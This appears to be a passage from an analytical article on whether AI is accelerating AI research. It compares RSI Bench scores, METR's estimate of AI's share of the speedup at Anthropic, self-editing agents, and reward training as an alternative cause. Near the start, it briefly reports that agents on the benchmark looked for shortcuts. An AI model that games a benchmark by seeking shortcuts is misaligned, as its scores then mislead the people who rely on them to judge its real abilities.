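OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models, averaging 29.7% over three attempts at each task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. On tasks about pre-training, the text-training stage, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts, so a lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures.

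A perfect score may be impossible, since it can require zero error, and the reviewers accepted only tasks that were still hard for leading models. An average of 30% therefore doesn't mean that agents can do 30% of AI research. It's hard to know whether 30% is poor without scores for people who had the same time and chips. An improvement of 6% on a method that experts have refined for years might be a good result for a day's work.

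RSI Bench's compute limit could also explain part of the weakness at pre-training, because many improvements at that stage show up only in larger runs. OpenRSI, a separate academic project still in preview, is preparing tasks closer to real AI development. One pre-training task on the OpenRSI Index uses 18,432 H100-hours per run, about 1,500 times RSI Bench's limit. Scores on RSI Bench are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly five percentage points higher about a month later.

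RSI Bench and METR's estimate are compatible. An agent that sets up experiments in minutes can greatly help a researcher who already knows which ones are worth running, even if the agent would choose badly by itself. Suppose one idea in ten is good and a researcher can usually tell which. Letting agents implement the researcher's choices could double the pace of progress, while an agent choosing for itself would spend most of its 12 hours on bad ideas.

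### Which route gets the credit?

Most of the measured speedup comes from AI working for people at a laboratory. Claude writes code, runs experiments and looks for faults, while people decide what to pursue and which results go into the next model. Brinsa says METR mainly describes AI helping people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training. If METR's 80% figure is right, most of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from this kind of help.

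Almost none of the speedup can be credited to self-modification. AIDE² and the other self-editing agents improved on small sets of tasks, but there is no public measurement of how much such systems contribute to the pace of development at a leading company. The distinction between self-modification and other AI contributions is not sharp, however. When Claude writes code that Anthropic uses to train the next Claude, it helps change how its successor learns. People still set the goal and can reject the change, so the feedback loop runs through the whole company and the model controls only part of it.

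The role of reward training is much harder to determine, because it could have contributed in two ways. It probably made the agents good enough at coding and research to be useful, in which case it contributed to everything they do. It may also have raised the benchmark scores directly, without the agents' help. METR's 80% figure doesn't divide AI's contribution by training method, so it can't show how much of that contribution came from reward training making the agents useful.

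The direct effect could account for a large part of what METR measured. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread that is still running, that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI research assistants, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic had no such speedup in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. On this view, the simplest explanation is that large-scale reward training doubled each company's rate of improvement once, and did so later at Anthropic.

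Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) supports part of this explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 is also consistent with the explanation. METR's finding about computing doesn't rule it out either, since a company could move computing from text training to reward training without increasing the total any faster.

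Anthropic gave METR data that nostalgebraist lacked, covering both text training and reward training and the computing used for each. With that data, METR's staff still judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October. The OpenAI figures also show that progress outside reward training can speed up. OpenAI measured log-perplexity in its base models, before any reward training, so reward training of those models can't have caused the faster gains. More computing, better text or better algorithms could have, and earlier reward-trained models may have helped produce the text and the algorithms.

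Reward training could therefore directly account for anywhere from a small part to most of the acceleration at Anthropic. If it accounts for most, METR's 80% is too high, and extrapolations that depend on that figure greatly overestimate the feedback loop's starting strength.
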